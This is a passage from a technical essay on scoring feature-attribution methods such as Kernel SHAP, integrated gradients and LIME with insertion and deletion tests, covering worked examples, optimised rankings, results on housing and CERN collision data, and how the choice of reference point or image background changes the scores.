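In the three-predictor example, the Shapley ranking has the lower insertion ABC but the higher combined score. This holds generally: if no interaction involves more than two predictors, no ranking has a higher combined score than the Shapley ranking. Hama and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from adding their formulas for the two ABCs:

combined score = Σ_{u ≠ ∅} (n + 1 − first(u) − last(u)) × Δ_u

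Let rankⱼ be the position of predictor j in the insertion order. A single predictor is both the first and the last member of its set, so its weight is n + 1 − 2 rankⱼ. A pair of predictors i and k has a weight of n + 1 − rankᵢ − rankₖ, which is the average of their individual weights. The interaction therefore contributes exactly as much as if half of it had belonged to each predictor. The Shapley value makes the same split, so

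combined score = Σⱼ (n + 1 − 2 rankⱼ) × φⱼ

The weights fall by 2 at each position, from n − 1 to −(n − 1), so the best order runs from the largest Shapley value to the smallest. In the example, the formula gives 2 × 2.25 + 0 × 1.25 − 2 × 1 = 2.5, which matches the table.

If a model has only pairwise interactions, exact Shapley values always come first or tie on the combined score, so that result is not new evidence of their quality. If another method beats them for some pair of points, the model must have an interaction of three or more predictors between those points.

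The result can fail when three predictors interact, because the interaction's weight depends only on which of them come first and last in the ranking, while its contribution to the Shapley values is divided among all three. The smallest counterexample needs four predictors. With three, the only three-way interaction contains every predictor, so it has zero weight in any order and adds the same amount to every Shapley value.

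Suppose predictors 1, 2 and 3 have no effect alone or in pairs, but raise the prediction by 3 once all three have changed. Predictor 4 adds 1.1 by itself. The Shapley values are 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, so predictor 4 goes first. Predictors 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so only the position of predictor 4 matters:

| Ranking | Insertion curve | Deletion curve | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 4.1 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 4.1 | 0.3 |
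| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1.1, 1.1, 4.1 | 0, 0, 0, 1.1, 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1.1, 4.1 | 0, 0, 1.1, 1.1, 4.1 | −1.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 4.1 | 0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 4.1 | −0.3 |

Moving predictor 4 from first to second lowers the insertion AUC by 1.1. But it lowers the deletion AUC by 1.9, because the deletion test now leaves predictor 1 until the last step, which delays the interaction. The Shapley ranking scores worse in this way whenever the effect of predictor 4 is between 1 and 1.5.

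### Choosing different weights

One response to these failures is to change the weights in the Shapley value. The Shapley value groups a predictor's effects by how many other predictors are already present, averages within each group, and then averages the groups with equal weight. *WeightedSHAP* proposes trying several unequal weightings and keeping the one that scores best. The resulting attributions no longer add up to the change in the prediction, but this doesn't matter for ranking predictors.

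The score it uses is the prediction recovery error:

Σₖ |f(x) − E[f(X) | the top k predictors of x]|

A lower score is better, and predictors are ranked by the absolute size of their attributions. The score averages over the values the missing predictors are likely to have, given the known ones, instead of using a reference point.

On this score, the Shapley ranking can fail with only two predictors. One of the paper's examples is the linear model f = 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both predictors are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Take the point x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 2, where the prediction is 0.5:

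- Given only x₁, the expected value of x₂ is −0.6 and the expected prediction is −2.1, an error of 2.6.
- Given only x₂, the expected value of x₁ is 1.2 and the expected prediction is 3.8, an error of 3.3.

So x₁ should come first, but the Shapley values are −2.7 and 3.2, which put x₂ first. The paper plots the region where such mistakes happen and finds that it grows with the correlation. For this model, the region contains about 2.5 per cent of points when the correlation is 0.2 and 9 per cent when it is 0.6.

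This doesn't contradict the result that ranking by Shapley value always gives the best insertion ABC when there are two predictors. The insertion ABC is best with the highest intermediate prediction, which here is 3.8. The recovery error is lowest with the intermediate prediction closest to 0.5, and 3.8 is too high.

The paper also simulates a linear model with 100 predictors and a correlation of 0.6. The Shapley ranking has a recovery error of 1.65. Ranking each predictor only by its effect when all the others are known reduces the error to 1.49, although that effect is harder to estimate accurately. Choosing among weightings reduces the error to 0.77.

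The experiments on real data include four regression datasets: abalone, Boston house prices, airfoil noise and white wine. Each model is a set of gradient-boosted trees, and the experimenters tripled the number of predictors by adding artificial ones correlated with the originals. WeightedSHAP had lower recovery errors than the Shapley value on all four datasets. However, it chooses from 13 weightings separately for each prediction, and the Shapley weighting is one of them, so it can't do worse on the score it uses to choose, apart from errors in estimating that score.

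The squared error against the true answers when only the top-ranked predictors are available is more informative, because WeightedSHAP doesn't use the true answers to choose its weights. On the airfoil data, WeightedSHAP reached an error of 0.53 with 10 of the 15 predictors. The Shapley ranking did not reach an error that low with any number of predictors.

### Searching for the best subsets

Li and colleagues drop the fixed formula altogether. Their method for decision trees, TreeGrad-Ranker, looks for a set S of predictors that gives a high prediction on its own and leaves a low prediction for the rest:

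D(S) = ½ × (v(S) − v(all predictors outside S))

They call this objective "closely related" to doing well on both insertion and deletion. In fact, there is an exact link. After k steps of the insertion test, the predictors still to change are the ones that the deletion test changes in its first n − k steps. Pairing up the points on the two curves in this way gives

combined score = 2 × Σₖ D(top k predictors), for k = 1 to n − 1

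This holds for either of the two starting points, provided both curves have the same ends. Li and colleagues fill in missing predictors from the training data instead of a single reference point, but the algebra is the same.

They prove two results about attributions such as the Shapley value. The first covers any method whose attributions are linear in the model, provided there are more than three predictors. For each such method, there are two sets S₁ and S₂ for which no rule based on the attributions does better than random guessing, in the worst case, at identifying which set has the larger D. A model has 2ⁿ predictions for different subsets, and n attributions aren't enough to determine them all. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even though S₁ is better in one and S₂ is better in the other.

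The proposition shows that bad cases exist but not how often they occur, so Li and colleagues' summary, that linear methods are no better than random at optimising D, is easy to misread. If interactions involve at most two predictors, D(S) is exactly half the difference between the total Shapley value inside S and the total outside it, so the Shapley values are enough to find the best set.

The second proposition shows that ranking by Shapley value amounts to replacing the model with its best linear approximation, under a particular set of weights, and then choosing the k predictors that maximise D for that approximation. The quality of the ranking therefore depends on how good the approximation is.

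TreeGrad-Ranker works on the original objective:

1. Give each predictor a probability of being in S, starting at 0.5.
2. Compute how the expected value of D changes as each probability changes. For a tree with L leaves, this takes time proportional to L.
3. Move the probabilities in the direction that increases D, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then rank the predictors by their average slope over all the steps.

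A single step gives the Banzhaf value, which is the unweighted average of each predictor's effect over all subsets of the other predictors. Later steps shift this average towards subsets with a higher D.

Li and colleagues ran 100 steps per prediction. They tested the method on nine datasets. Three of these, on Twitter activity, superconductors and wave energy, were for regression and had 48 to 81 predictors. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree and explained 200 of its predictions. The competitors included the Shapley value, eight other weightings, the Banzhaf value and, as a demanding comparison, the best of these for each prediction.

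For the regression datasets, they publish the average insertion and deletion curves but not the areas under them, so the size of any improvement is hard to judge. When discussing the decision-tree experiments, they report a significant lead on insertion but only "competitive" results on deletion, but in the abstract they claim significantly better performance on both. They also found that the weighting with the best insertion score often didn't have the best deletion score.

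### Training a network on the curves

Ra-NEM, a method from Møller and colleagues, trains a neural network to produce rankings with a large area under the insertion curve. They tested it only on image classifiers, but the objective would also make sense for tabular data.

The area under the curve is the average over k of the model's output when only the top k pixels are visible, so Ra-NEM can estimate it at each training step from a few random values of k. For each k, it hides all but the top k pixels and rewards the network if the classifier still gives a high probability to its original answer. Sorting has no useful gradient, so the method adds random noise to the scores and replaces the hard cut-off between visible and hidden pixels with a smooth one.

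Møller and colleagues trained the Ra-NEM network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. Its insertion AUC minus deletion AUC averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for IG. It came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong part of an image because it predicts the ranking in a single pass, while methods like RISE run experiments on the particular image.

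These averages mix a blurred background with a blank one, but Ra-NEM also led when both tests used the same background. On the ConvNeXt classifier with a blank background, it scored 0.466, compared with 0.267 for RISE and 0.191 for IG.

Møller and colleagues also note that a single ranking can give the best set of pixels at every size if the best set of k pixels is always contained in the best set of k + 1. They acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic for many models, and it fails in the four-predictor example above. There, the best single predictor to change is number 4, which raises the prediction to 1.1, but the best three are 1, 2 and 3, which raise it to 3. A ranking that puts 4 first cannot have 1, 2 and 3 as its top three, so even a perfect optimiser cannot find a ranking that is best at every size.

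### Is the highest-scoring ranking the best explanation?

For a small table, dynamic programming can find the best ranking without a neural network or gradient ascent. The insertion AUC sums the predictions made as predictors are changed one at a time. The best order for changing a set of predictors is therefore the best order for one of its subsets with one fewer predictor, followed by the remaining predictor. Finding the best order for each set, from smallest to largest, gives the highest possible AUC. A similar calculation works for the combined score.

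Finding the maximum score takes about 524,000 simple comparisons with 16 predictors, as in the collision data. It needs no extra predictions, because Hama and colleagues had already run the model at every hybrid point to compute the exact Shapley values. They don't report the maximum score, which would show how much the score from the Shapley ranking could be improved.

The three-predictor example suggests that the best score does not always mean the best explanation, so this calculation does not settle the question even for small tables. The ranking with the best insertion score puts predictor 3 ahead of predictor 2, although predictor 2 has twice the effect on its own. That order is right for someone who has already changed predictor 1 and wants to know what to change next, but it misleads someone asking how much each predictor contributed. This ranking also does worse than the Shapley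 ranking on deletion, with an ABC of −0.5 instead of 0.5.

Hama and colleagues similarly consider the AUC and the Shapley value reasonable proxies for each other, and don't treat the disagreement as a fault in either, since the two are defined differently. The best-scoring order also lacks the sizes of the features' contributions, which Shapley values provide, so it can't show whether the top two features were close. Ra-NEM has the same limitation because only the order of its scores is meaningful, as Møller and colleagues note.

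There is some evidence that optimising a score can also improve results on other measures. Ra-NEM did well on measures that it wasn't trained on. ResNet50's predicted class changed after 17 per cent of an image was removed in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24 per cent in RISE's order. Ra-NEM's rankings were also the least sensitive to small changes in the image, on average over the four classifiers. The lower squared error of WeightedSHAP on the airfoil data is a similar result. But most of these measures also involve hiding or revealing inputs in order, so they are closely related to the scores being optimised.

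*WeightedSHAP* accepts that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and recommends choosing the score to suit the user's purpose. That is sensible if the purpose is to recover a prediction from a few predictors, or to find the changes that raise it fastest. But it makes comparisons harder, because a method that optimises a score has an advantage on that score over methods that don't. A fair comparison between Kernel SHAP and an optimised ranking would need a test that neither was designed for, such as one using a model whose important predictors are known in advance.

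## Which methods scored best on the housing and collision data?

Hama and colleagues compared the six methods on both datasets under the counterfactual policy, which pairs each target with a similar observation that has a very different prediction. Kernel SHAP had the highest average score in three of the four comparisons and practically tied with IG and DeepLIFT in the fourth. LIME scored a little lower. Input times gradient scored less than half as much as Kernel SHAP, and the plain gradient did no better than a random ordering.

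### House prices in Bangalore

The housing data list scraped prices of new and resale houses and each house's amenities. According to Baselight's *Housing Prices In Metropolitan Areas Of India*, a copy of the original Kaggle description, the value 9 marks an amenity that the source didn't mention, so the house may still have it. Hama and colleagues kept only the complete records, which excluded most of the 6,207 houses in Bangalore.

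The paper reports 1,591 complete records, with 80 per cent used for training and 391 held out. These numbers are inconsistent, since 20 per cent of 1,591 is about 318. The most likely explanation is that 1,591 is a misprint for 1,951, because a fifth of 1,951 is 390.2, which rounds up to 391.

Floor area and number of bedrooms are continuous, and the other 36 predictors are binary. The model is a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers of 333, 465, 86 and 234 units. It has about 229,000 weights, well over 100 for each house in the training data, and predicts the price in units of 10 million rupees. House prices are hard to predict because they are heavily skewed, but the test measures how well each method explains this network, whether or not its predictions are accurate.

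The average scores for the 391 held-out houses, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| Method | Insertion ABC | Deletion ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 (0.034) | 0.423 (0.032) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 (0.033) | 0.422 (0.032) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 (0.032) | 0.425 (0.031) |
| LIME | 0.499 (0.028) | 0.395 (0.032) |
| Input times gradient | 0.206 (0.027) | 0.185 (0.029) |
| Plain gradient | −0.093 (0.026) | −0.098 (0.029) |
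| Random ordering | −0.020 (0.023) | −0.023 (0.012) |
| Kernel SHAP minus IG | 0.057 (0.007) | 0.001 (0.003) |

Dividing Kernel SHAP's insertion score by the 38 predictors gives 0.0165, or about 165,000 rupees per predictor. On average, the predicted price is this far above the straight line as the test changes one house into the other.

The score varies a lot between pairs of houses. The standard error is 0.034 with 391 houses, so the standard deviation is about 0.67, which is larger than the average score. Hama and colleagues' histogram of the Kernel SHAP scores has a long tail, so a minority of pairs with very large scores pull up the average.

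The last row of the table is the best evidence on whether Kernel SHAP beats IG. On insertion, Kernel SHAP leads by 0.057, and the standard error of the difference is 0.007, so the lead is about eight standard errors. The gap could easily be chance if judged by the two methods' separate standard errors, but those include the variation between pairs of houses. Both methods explained the same pairs, so most of that variation cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The lead is small, at roughly 15,000 rupees per predictor, and there is no sign of one on deletion.

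The published table has no paired comparison for the other methods, so it's harder to tell whether IG's lead of 0.024 over DeepLIFT on insertion is more than noise.

### Electron collisions at CERN

The collision data are 100,000 events selected from the CMS experiment at CERN. *Events with two electrons from 2010* (McCauley, 2014) describes them as a release for education that isn't suitable for a full physics analysis. The 16 predictors are eight measurements for each of the two particles: energy, three components of momentum, transverse momentum, two measures of direction, and charge.

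The model predicts the invariant mass of the pair, in GeV, which ranges from 2 to 110 in these data. Physicists can calculate this mass from the energies E and momenta p of the two particles:

M² ≈ (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

Hama and colleagues found that this formula was accurate to within 0.6 per cent on average. They also point out that only eight of the predictors, the momentum components and the charges, are independent. The rest can be computed from the momenta.

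The charges are the only binary predictors in the collision data, and they don't appear in the formula, so a network that had learned the physics would ignore them. Casting a predictor to a continuous variable can't do much harm when the model barely uses it, although Hama and colleagues credit IG for doing well here despite casting the charges. The housing data, with 36 binary predictors, are a much harder test of casting.

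The collision network has six hidden layers. It learned from 79,931 collisions and is very accurate overall, although it underestimates the highest masses. These are the average scores for 2,000 held-out collisions:

| Method | Insertion ABC | Deletion ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 18.535 (0.215) | 16.752 (0.176) |
| Integrated gradients | 18.289 (0.213) | 16.315 (0.173) |
| DeepLIFT | 18.118 (0.211) | 16.646 (0.176) |
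| LIME | 17.319 (0.209) | 15.845 (0.170) |
| Input times gradient | 7.620 (0.216) | 7.940 (0.187) |
| Plain gradient | −1.310 (0.252) | 0.226 (0.256) |
| Random ordering | −0.380 (0.175) | −0.268 (0.179) |
| Kernel SHAP minus IG | 0.246 (0.025) | 0.437 (0.025) |

Kernel SHAP's insertion score is equivalent to about 1.2 GeV per predictor. It beats IG by 10 standard errors on insertion and 17 on deletion, but these gaps are only 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of Kernel SHAP's scores. Kernel SHAP evaluated every hybrid point for these data, so sampling noise can't have worsened its scores. DeepLIFT does worse than IG on insertion but better on deletion, and its combined score is slightly higher (34.8 against 34.6).

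The four best methods all score higher on insertion than on deletion on both datasets. The two scores would be equal in an additive model, so both networks must have interactions between features. The random orderings show little sign of these interactions, because their average insertion and deletion scores are both slightly below zero rather than on opposite sides of it. Positive and negative interactions may largely cancel.

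### Why the gradient methods did badly

The four methods that use the reference point scored best. Hama and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since the ABC is defined in terms of that point.

A linear model shows how much the plain gradient loses by ignoring it. If predictor j has a slope of βⱼ, changing it from its target value to its reference value has an effect of

δⱼ = βⱼ (x'ⱼ − xⱼ)

The gradient ranks the predictors by βⱼ alone. If we swap the target and the reference, every δⱼ changes sign but the ranking stays the same, so an insertion ABC of 5 becomes −5. If a set contains every pair in both directions, the scores average exactly zero, however accurate the slopes are. The real networks aren't linear and the pairs aren't perfectly balanced, but similar cancellation seems to explain the collision scores of −1.310 and 0.226.

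On the housing data, the plain gradient scores more than three standard errors below zero on both tests, so cancellation can't fully explain the result. Hama and colleagues suggest that scaling may contribute. They measured each continuous predictor in standard deviations, regardless of how much it differs between two particular houses.

Captum may also have removed the signs of the slopes. It returns absolute values by default, and Hama and colleagues say they used its default settings. Restoring the signs might not help much, because the argument about swapping the two points applies to any ranking that ignores the reference. Murphy and Shrestha also found that plain gradients often fail on directional insertion.

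Hama and colleagues note that input times gradient did better than one might expect. A plausible reason is that one can partly infer the direction of change from the target's values. If the target house has a gym, for example, the only possible change is to remove it. Similarly, a collision with unusually high energy will tend to have a reference with lower energy. Multiplying the gradient by the target's value uses this information, provided that the signs are then reversed to describe a change away from the target. The method still doesn't account for how far each predictor will move.

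More sophisticated methods also score poorly if they do not use the reference point. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* tested cohort Shapley, which never runs the model on hybrid points. It averages the predictions for real observations that resemble the target, and its attributions explain how the target differs from the average observation. On the same collision pairs, it scored 5.807 for insertion and 5.884 for deletion, lower than input times gradient.

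The paper's main comparison instead measures how quickly the average prediction for similar observations moves, without using hybrid points. There, cohort Shapley scored 10.213 on insertion, while IG scored 2.260 when averaged over every pair of collisions. The researchers added the ordinary test afterwards because the main comparison could be considered unfair to methods like IG. Cohort Shapley's low score on the ordinary test therefore doesn't mean its attributions are bad. They measure something different from what the ABC tests.

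### Why LIME came fourth

LIME does use the reference point, so its lower scores need another explanation. It may have had too few samples. Captum bases each LIME explanation on 25 predictions by default, while Kernel SHAP used 120,000 for each house. With that default and 38 predictors, LIME would have had fewer predictions than coefficients to estimate.

Captum's default version of LIME also uses a lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. Because each predictor is switched on in about half of the samples, a penalty of 0.01 removes effects smaller than about 0.04. That threshold is a negligible 0.04 GeV for the collisions but 400,000 rupees for the houses. Predictors with smaller effects would all tie at zero. This could explain why LIME reached 94 per cent of Kernel SHAP's combined score on the collisions but only 85 per cent on the houses.

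The settings depend on the software version. Captum's *Lime*, an older documentation page, lists the same 25 samples but a penalty of 1. A penalty that large would have removed housing effects of up to about 40 million rupees and left almost nothing to rank, so LIME's respectable score of 0.499 suggests the tests used the smaller penalty.

Random sampling also makes LIME's explanations vary from run to run. In experiments on classifiers, Patel found them 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP's. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of predictions.

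### Where Kernel SHAP and IG disagree

Averages could hide large disagreements between Kernel SHAP and IG on individual pairs, so Hama and colleagues also plotted the two methods' scores against each other. Most points lie close to the diagonal, and Kernel SHAP usually scores slightly better. The published standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.98 or higher between the two methods' scores in all four comparisons.

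For a few pairs, however, Kernel SHAP scores much higher than IG. Hama and colleagues examined the most extreme cases and found that a large gap on one test didn't imply a large gap on the other. Kernel SHAP scored far higher than IG on insertion but about the same on deletion for one pair of collisions, and the reverse was true for another.

This can happen because the two tests visit different hybrid points. Suppose that a target house costs 10, a larger floor area adds 4, and an extra bedroom and a gym add 1 each. The bedroom adds a further 3 if the house also has the larger floor area. Two methods agree that floor area comes first but disagree about the other two predictors:

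| Ranking | Insertion curve | Insertion ABC | Deletion curve | Deletion ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, bedroom, gym | 10, 14, 18, 19 | 3 | 10, 11, 12, 19 | 6 |
| Area, gym, bedroom | 10, 14, 15, 19 | 0 | 10, 11, 12, 19 | 6 |

The insertion test changes the floor area first, so the bedroom is worth 4 by the time the rankings diverge, and ranking the gym ahead of it worsens the score. The deletion test changes the floor area last. Until then, the bedroom and the gym are worth the same, so ranking them in the wrong order doesn't affect the score.

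In an additive model, two methods would differ by the same amount on both tests, so these outliers must involve interactions. Interactions also weaken the correlation between a single method's insertion and deletion ABCs. Across the 2,000 collisions, this correlation was 0.820 for Kernel SHAP and 0.799 for IG, whereas it would be 1 for an additive model.

For most purposes, IG looks like a good substitute for Kernel SHAP on these two networks. Someone explaining one unusual prediction has more reason to run both, because the average gap is a poor guide to the worst cases.

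### Two datasets and two networks

The standard errors reflect how much the scores vary between targets for one trained network per dataset, so they don't show how much the scores would change after retraining. They may also be too small, because the target-reference pairs aren't independent. The counterfactual policy favours large differences in prediction, so one unusually expensive house could be the reference for many of its neighbours. If two houses are each other's reference, the same pair of points counts twice.

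Kernel SHAP's small lead over IG may not hold on data with many more predictors. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* includes a chemistry dataset with 1,024 binary predictors, too many to compute exact Shapley values. Cohort Shapley values estimated from 2,049 samples had an insertion ABC of 0.052, which rose to 0.149 with 500,000 samples. A gradient-based approximation scored 0.318 and took about half a second per molecule, compared with 75 seconds for the 500,000-sample estimate. The Shapley estimates were right on average, but their errors put the predictors in the wrong order. Kernel SHAP could fall behind IG for the same reason if it used too few samples for the number of predictors.

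Both models are also multilayer perceptrons, which suit gradient methods. Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. IG doesn't work on these, and Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP removes the main obstacle to computing exact Shapley values for them. The case for IG as a substitute that takes less computation therefore applies mainly to neural networks.

Finally, average scores on trained networks don't show what kind of behaviour a method explains badly. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with small hand-built neural networks, each with one known behaviour and paired with synthetic data. In one network, a binary feature cancels the effect of a continuous one. In another, the output depends on a feature exactly when its value is zero, which is a problem for methods that multiply by the input. The housing network may well contain both kinds of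 behaviour, but we can't tell from input times gradient's score of 0.206 how much either one hurt its performance.

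## How much does the reference point change the results?

Kernel SHAP ranked first on the collision data under every reference policy, but the order of the other methods changed. Hama and colleagues repeated their comparison twice, first pairing each collision with a random one (the one-to-one policy) and then using the mean of every predictor as the reference for all collisions (the average policy). Under the average policy, input times gradient scored almost as high as Kernel SHAP on insertion, while LIME scored only half as high.

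| | Counterfactual | One-to-one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, insertion ABC | 18.535 | 30.392 | 23.518 |
| Kernel SHAP, deletion ABC | 16.752 | 11.806 | 7.621 |
| Random ordering, insertion ABC | −0.380 | 3.795 | 4.242 |
| Random ordering, deletion ABC | −0.268 | −3.797 | −4.323 |
| Correlation between Kernel SHAP's two ABCs | 0.820 | −0.276 | 0.587 |

A higher score under one policy doesn't mean that the explanations are better, because the policies test different changes to the inputs. Two random collisions are typically √2 times as far from each other as a collision is from the average point. In a linear model with normally distributed predictors, scores under the average policy would therefore be 71 per cent of those under the one-to-one policy. Kernel SHAP's combined scores are 31.1 under the average policy and 42.2 under the one-to-one policy, a ratio of 74 per cent,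 so distance alone could account for most of the difference.

Because the one-to-one policy uses each pair in both directions, Kernel SHAP's 2,000 scores contain only 1,000 different values. A standard error computed as if the scores were independent is therefore too small by a factor of √2.

### Why insertion scores are higher than deletion scores

The random orderings help to explain the large gap between Kernel SHAP's insertion and deletion scores. Under the one-to-one policy, the random orderings' average insertion and deletion scores add up to almost zero, as the formulas for the expected ABC imply. The signs of these averages show that the network's predictions for hybrid collisions tend to lie above the straight line, by an average of about 0.25 GeV per hybrid point under the one-to-one policy and 0.28 GeV under the average policy.

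Interactions must therefore be negative on balance. If predictors interacted only in pairs, the interactions would total about −1.3 GeV for the average one-to-one pair and −1.5 GeV under the average policy.

The formula for the mass suggests how this can happen. Suppose that in collision A, two electrons with 10 GeV of energy each fly in opposite directions. Their total momentum is zero, so the mass is 20 GeV. In collision B, the electrons have 50 GeV each and fly in nearly the same direction, with a total momentum of 98 GeV. The mass is √(100² − 98²), or about 19.9 GeV.

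Combining B's energies with A's momenta gives a mass of 100 GeV. Combining A's energies with B's momenta gives a negative number under the square root, so no such collision exists. Suppose a model predicts the lowest mass in the data, 2 GeV, for this second hybrid. If the energies are treated as one predictor and the momenta as another, the best ranking scores 80 on insertion but only 18 on deletion. A random ranking averages 31 on insertion and −31 on deletion.

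The real network also uses other measurements, such as transverse momentum, and may not follow the formula at hybrid points. But the example has the same pattern as the published scores. Masses can't be negative, and their distribution has a long upper tail, so predictions have more room to rise above the line than to fall below it.

Part of the gap between Kernel SHAP's two scores disappears if we subtract the random averages:

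| Policy | Insertion minus random | Deletion minus random |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 18.9 | 17.0 |
| One-to-one | 26.6 | 15.6 |
| Average | 19.3 | 11.9 |

Under the one-to-one policy, the gap falls from 18.6 to 11.0. The remaining 11.0 reflects how far changing features in Kernel SHAP's order can move the predictions in each direction.

Individual scores can be much more extreme. One insertion ABC was above 150 GeV, about five times Kernel SHAP's average under the one-to-one policy. Sixteen predictors give 15 hybrid points, so their predictions must average at least 10 GeV above the line. A score this large may depend more on how the network extrapolates to impossible collisions than on how it treats real ones, even though the ranking did produce very high predictions.

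Hybrid points that are all too heavy can also explain the negative correlation under the one-to-one policy. They raise the insertion ABC and lower the deletion ABC of the same pair. Writing I and D for the two scores,

Cov(I, D) = ¼ × [Var(I + D) − Var(I − D)]

The sum I + D is the combined score. The difference I − D measures how far the two curves together lie above the line. It comes entirely from interactions, so it is zero in an additive model. A correlation of −0.276 means that this difference varies more from pair to pair than the combined score does.

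The counterfactual policy probably avoids this because it uses nearby references. Halving the change in every predictor halves each predictor's effect in a linear model, but it divides the interaction between two multiplied predictors by four.

Distance isn't the whole explanation, though. The average point is closer to most collisions than a random collision is, yet random orderings score further from zero when the average point is the reference. Electrons fly in all directions, so their momentum components should nearly cancel when averaged, while their energies don't. The average point would then have plenty of energy but almost no momentum, which is impossible for an electron.

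### Why input times gradient did better

Under the counterfactual policy, input times gradient scored 7.620 on insertion, or 41 per cent of Kernel SHAP's score. Under the average policy it scored 21.610, or 92 per cent.

The likely reason is that the average policy uses the reference that input times gradient already assumes, an average collision with every standardised predictor at zero. The change in predictor j from the target to that point is 0 − xⱼ, and a linear estimate of its effect is

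δⱼ ≈ (0 − xⱼ) × ∂f/∂xⱼ

This is input times gradient with its sign reversed. In a linear model the estimate is exact, so the method would give the best possible order.

This explanation is inferred from the formulas. One could check it directly by moving the reference one standard deviation from the average in every predictor and repeating the test. If the explanation is right, the method's score should fall relative to Kernel SHAP's.

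LIME's score moved in the opposite direction, falling from 17.319 under the counterfactual policy to 11.892 under the average policy. LIME had the same reference point as Kernel SHAP in both cases, so a mismatched reference point can't be the cause. The cause may be stronger interactions, which act like noise when LIME fits its linear model. If Hama and colleagues kept Captum's small default sample, that noise would be harder to average out.

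Researchers who used only the average policy would have recommended input times gradient as a substitute for Kernel SHAP that needs less compute, but this would have been a bad recommendation under the counterfactual policy.

### Blank, blurred and noisy images

Image tests are at least as sensitive to the choice of reference. For the albatross photograph, switching from a black background to a blurred one raised the insertion AUC from 0.20 to 0.74, but it also raised the deletion AUC, where lower is better, from 0.27 to 0.98.

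*Back to the Baseline* shows that changing the background can reorder the methods even for a linear model. The paper compares setting a pixel to zero with adding random noise between 0 and 1 to its current value. When the test sets pixels to zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients, RISE and a method that hides one pixel at a time all give the best order, whereas the plain gradient gives the best order when the test adds noise.

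For example, take f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ at the target (0.2, 0.9, 0.5):

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing the value with zero | −0.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Average effect of adding noise | +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The plain gradient ranks the predictors x₁, x₂, x₃, whatever the test does to them. Input times gradient, with its sign reversed, ranks them x₃, x₁, x₂. Their insertion ABCs are:

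| Ranking | Replacing with zero | Adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| Input times gradient | 2.3 | −1.5 |

Each method gets the best possible score on one test and does worse than chance on the other.

The plain gradient does well with noise because the noise raises every predictor by the same average amount, ½. In effect, the reference is the target plus ½ in every predictor, so it moves with the target. A fixed reference, like those in the collision tests, changes each predictor by a different amount and sometimes in a different direction, and the gradient alone doesn't reflect these differences.

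(The paper states that ranking by slope from high to low minimises the deletion score under this noise. The sign is wrong, because raising the inputs with the largest slopes first gives the highest curve. The order is still the best one for the signed tests used in regression.)

The paper's experiments on deep networks tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 with 11 backgrounds, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed a lot with the background on the deletion test, but much less on the insertion test. The insertion ranking was less stable for a vision transformer, a different kind of network, than for ResNet50.

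That stability is less reassuring than it sounds, because the insertion test may reward methods for quickly making the image less unusual, whatever the background. The researchers measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal response to it with the closest response to a training image. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were unusual by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

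The researchers also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic. Filling gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem, because the model may put back the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, for example, the generative model may fill the gap with more snow. The researchers propose a background optimised to produce no activity in the network's penultimate layer. This improves the trade-off, but the background has to be recomputed for each network.

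A test on tabular data can avoid part of this problem by using two real observations as its endpoints. The hybrid points between them can still be unrealistic, as the collisions show. The average policy lacks this advantage because one of its endpoints isn't a real observation.

Another comparison on images gives a sense of the size of the effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored three versions of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs by DiffID, which is insertion AUC minus deletion AUC:

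| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary integrated gradients scores almost twice as high with a blurred baseline as with a zero one. The paper's proposed spectral version is the most stable, but the guided version beats it with the mean baseline.

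### When the method and the test use different references

In the tests by Hama and colleagues, the attribution method explains a prediction relative to the same reference point that the test moves towards. Many other studies use different reference points for the method and the test, so a low score may only reflect that mismatch.

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) varied the reference for four attribution methods on five tabular classification datasets. They then replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. No reference was best in every case. References near the data, such as a sample of training observations or the observation being explained with added noise, generally did well. The observation furthest from the one being explained, and values drawn uniformly from each feature's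 range, often did little better than the random control.

Haug and colleagues point out that the furthest observation may be an outlier. But their test never moves the target towards that observation, so the poor result doesn't show that the attributions were wrong about the difference between the two points.

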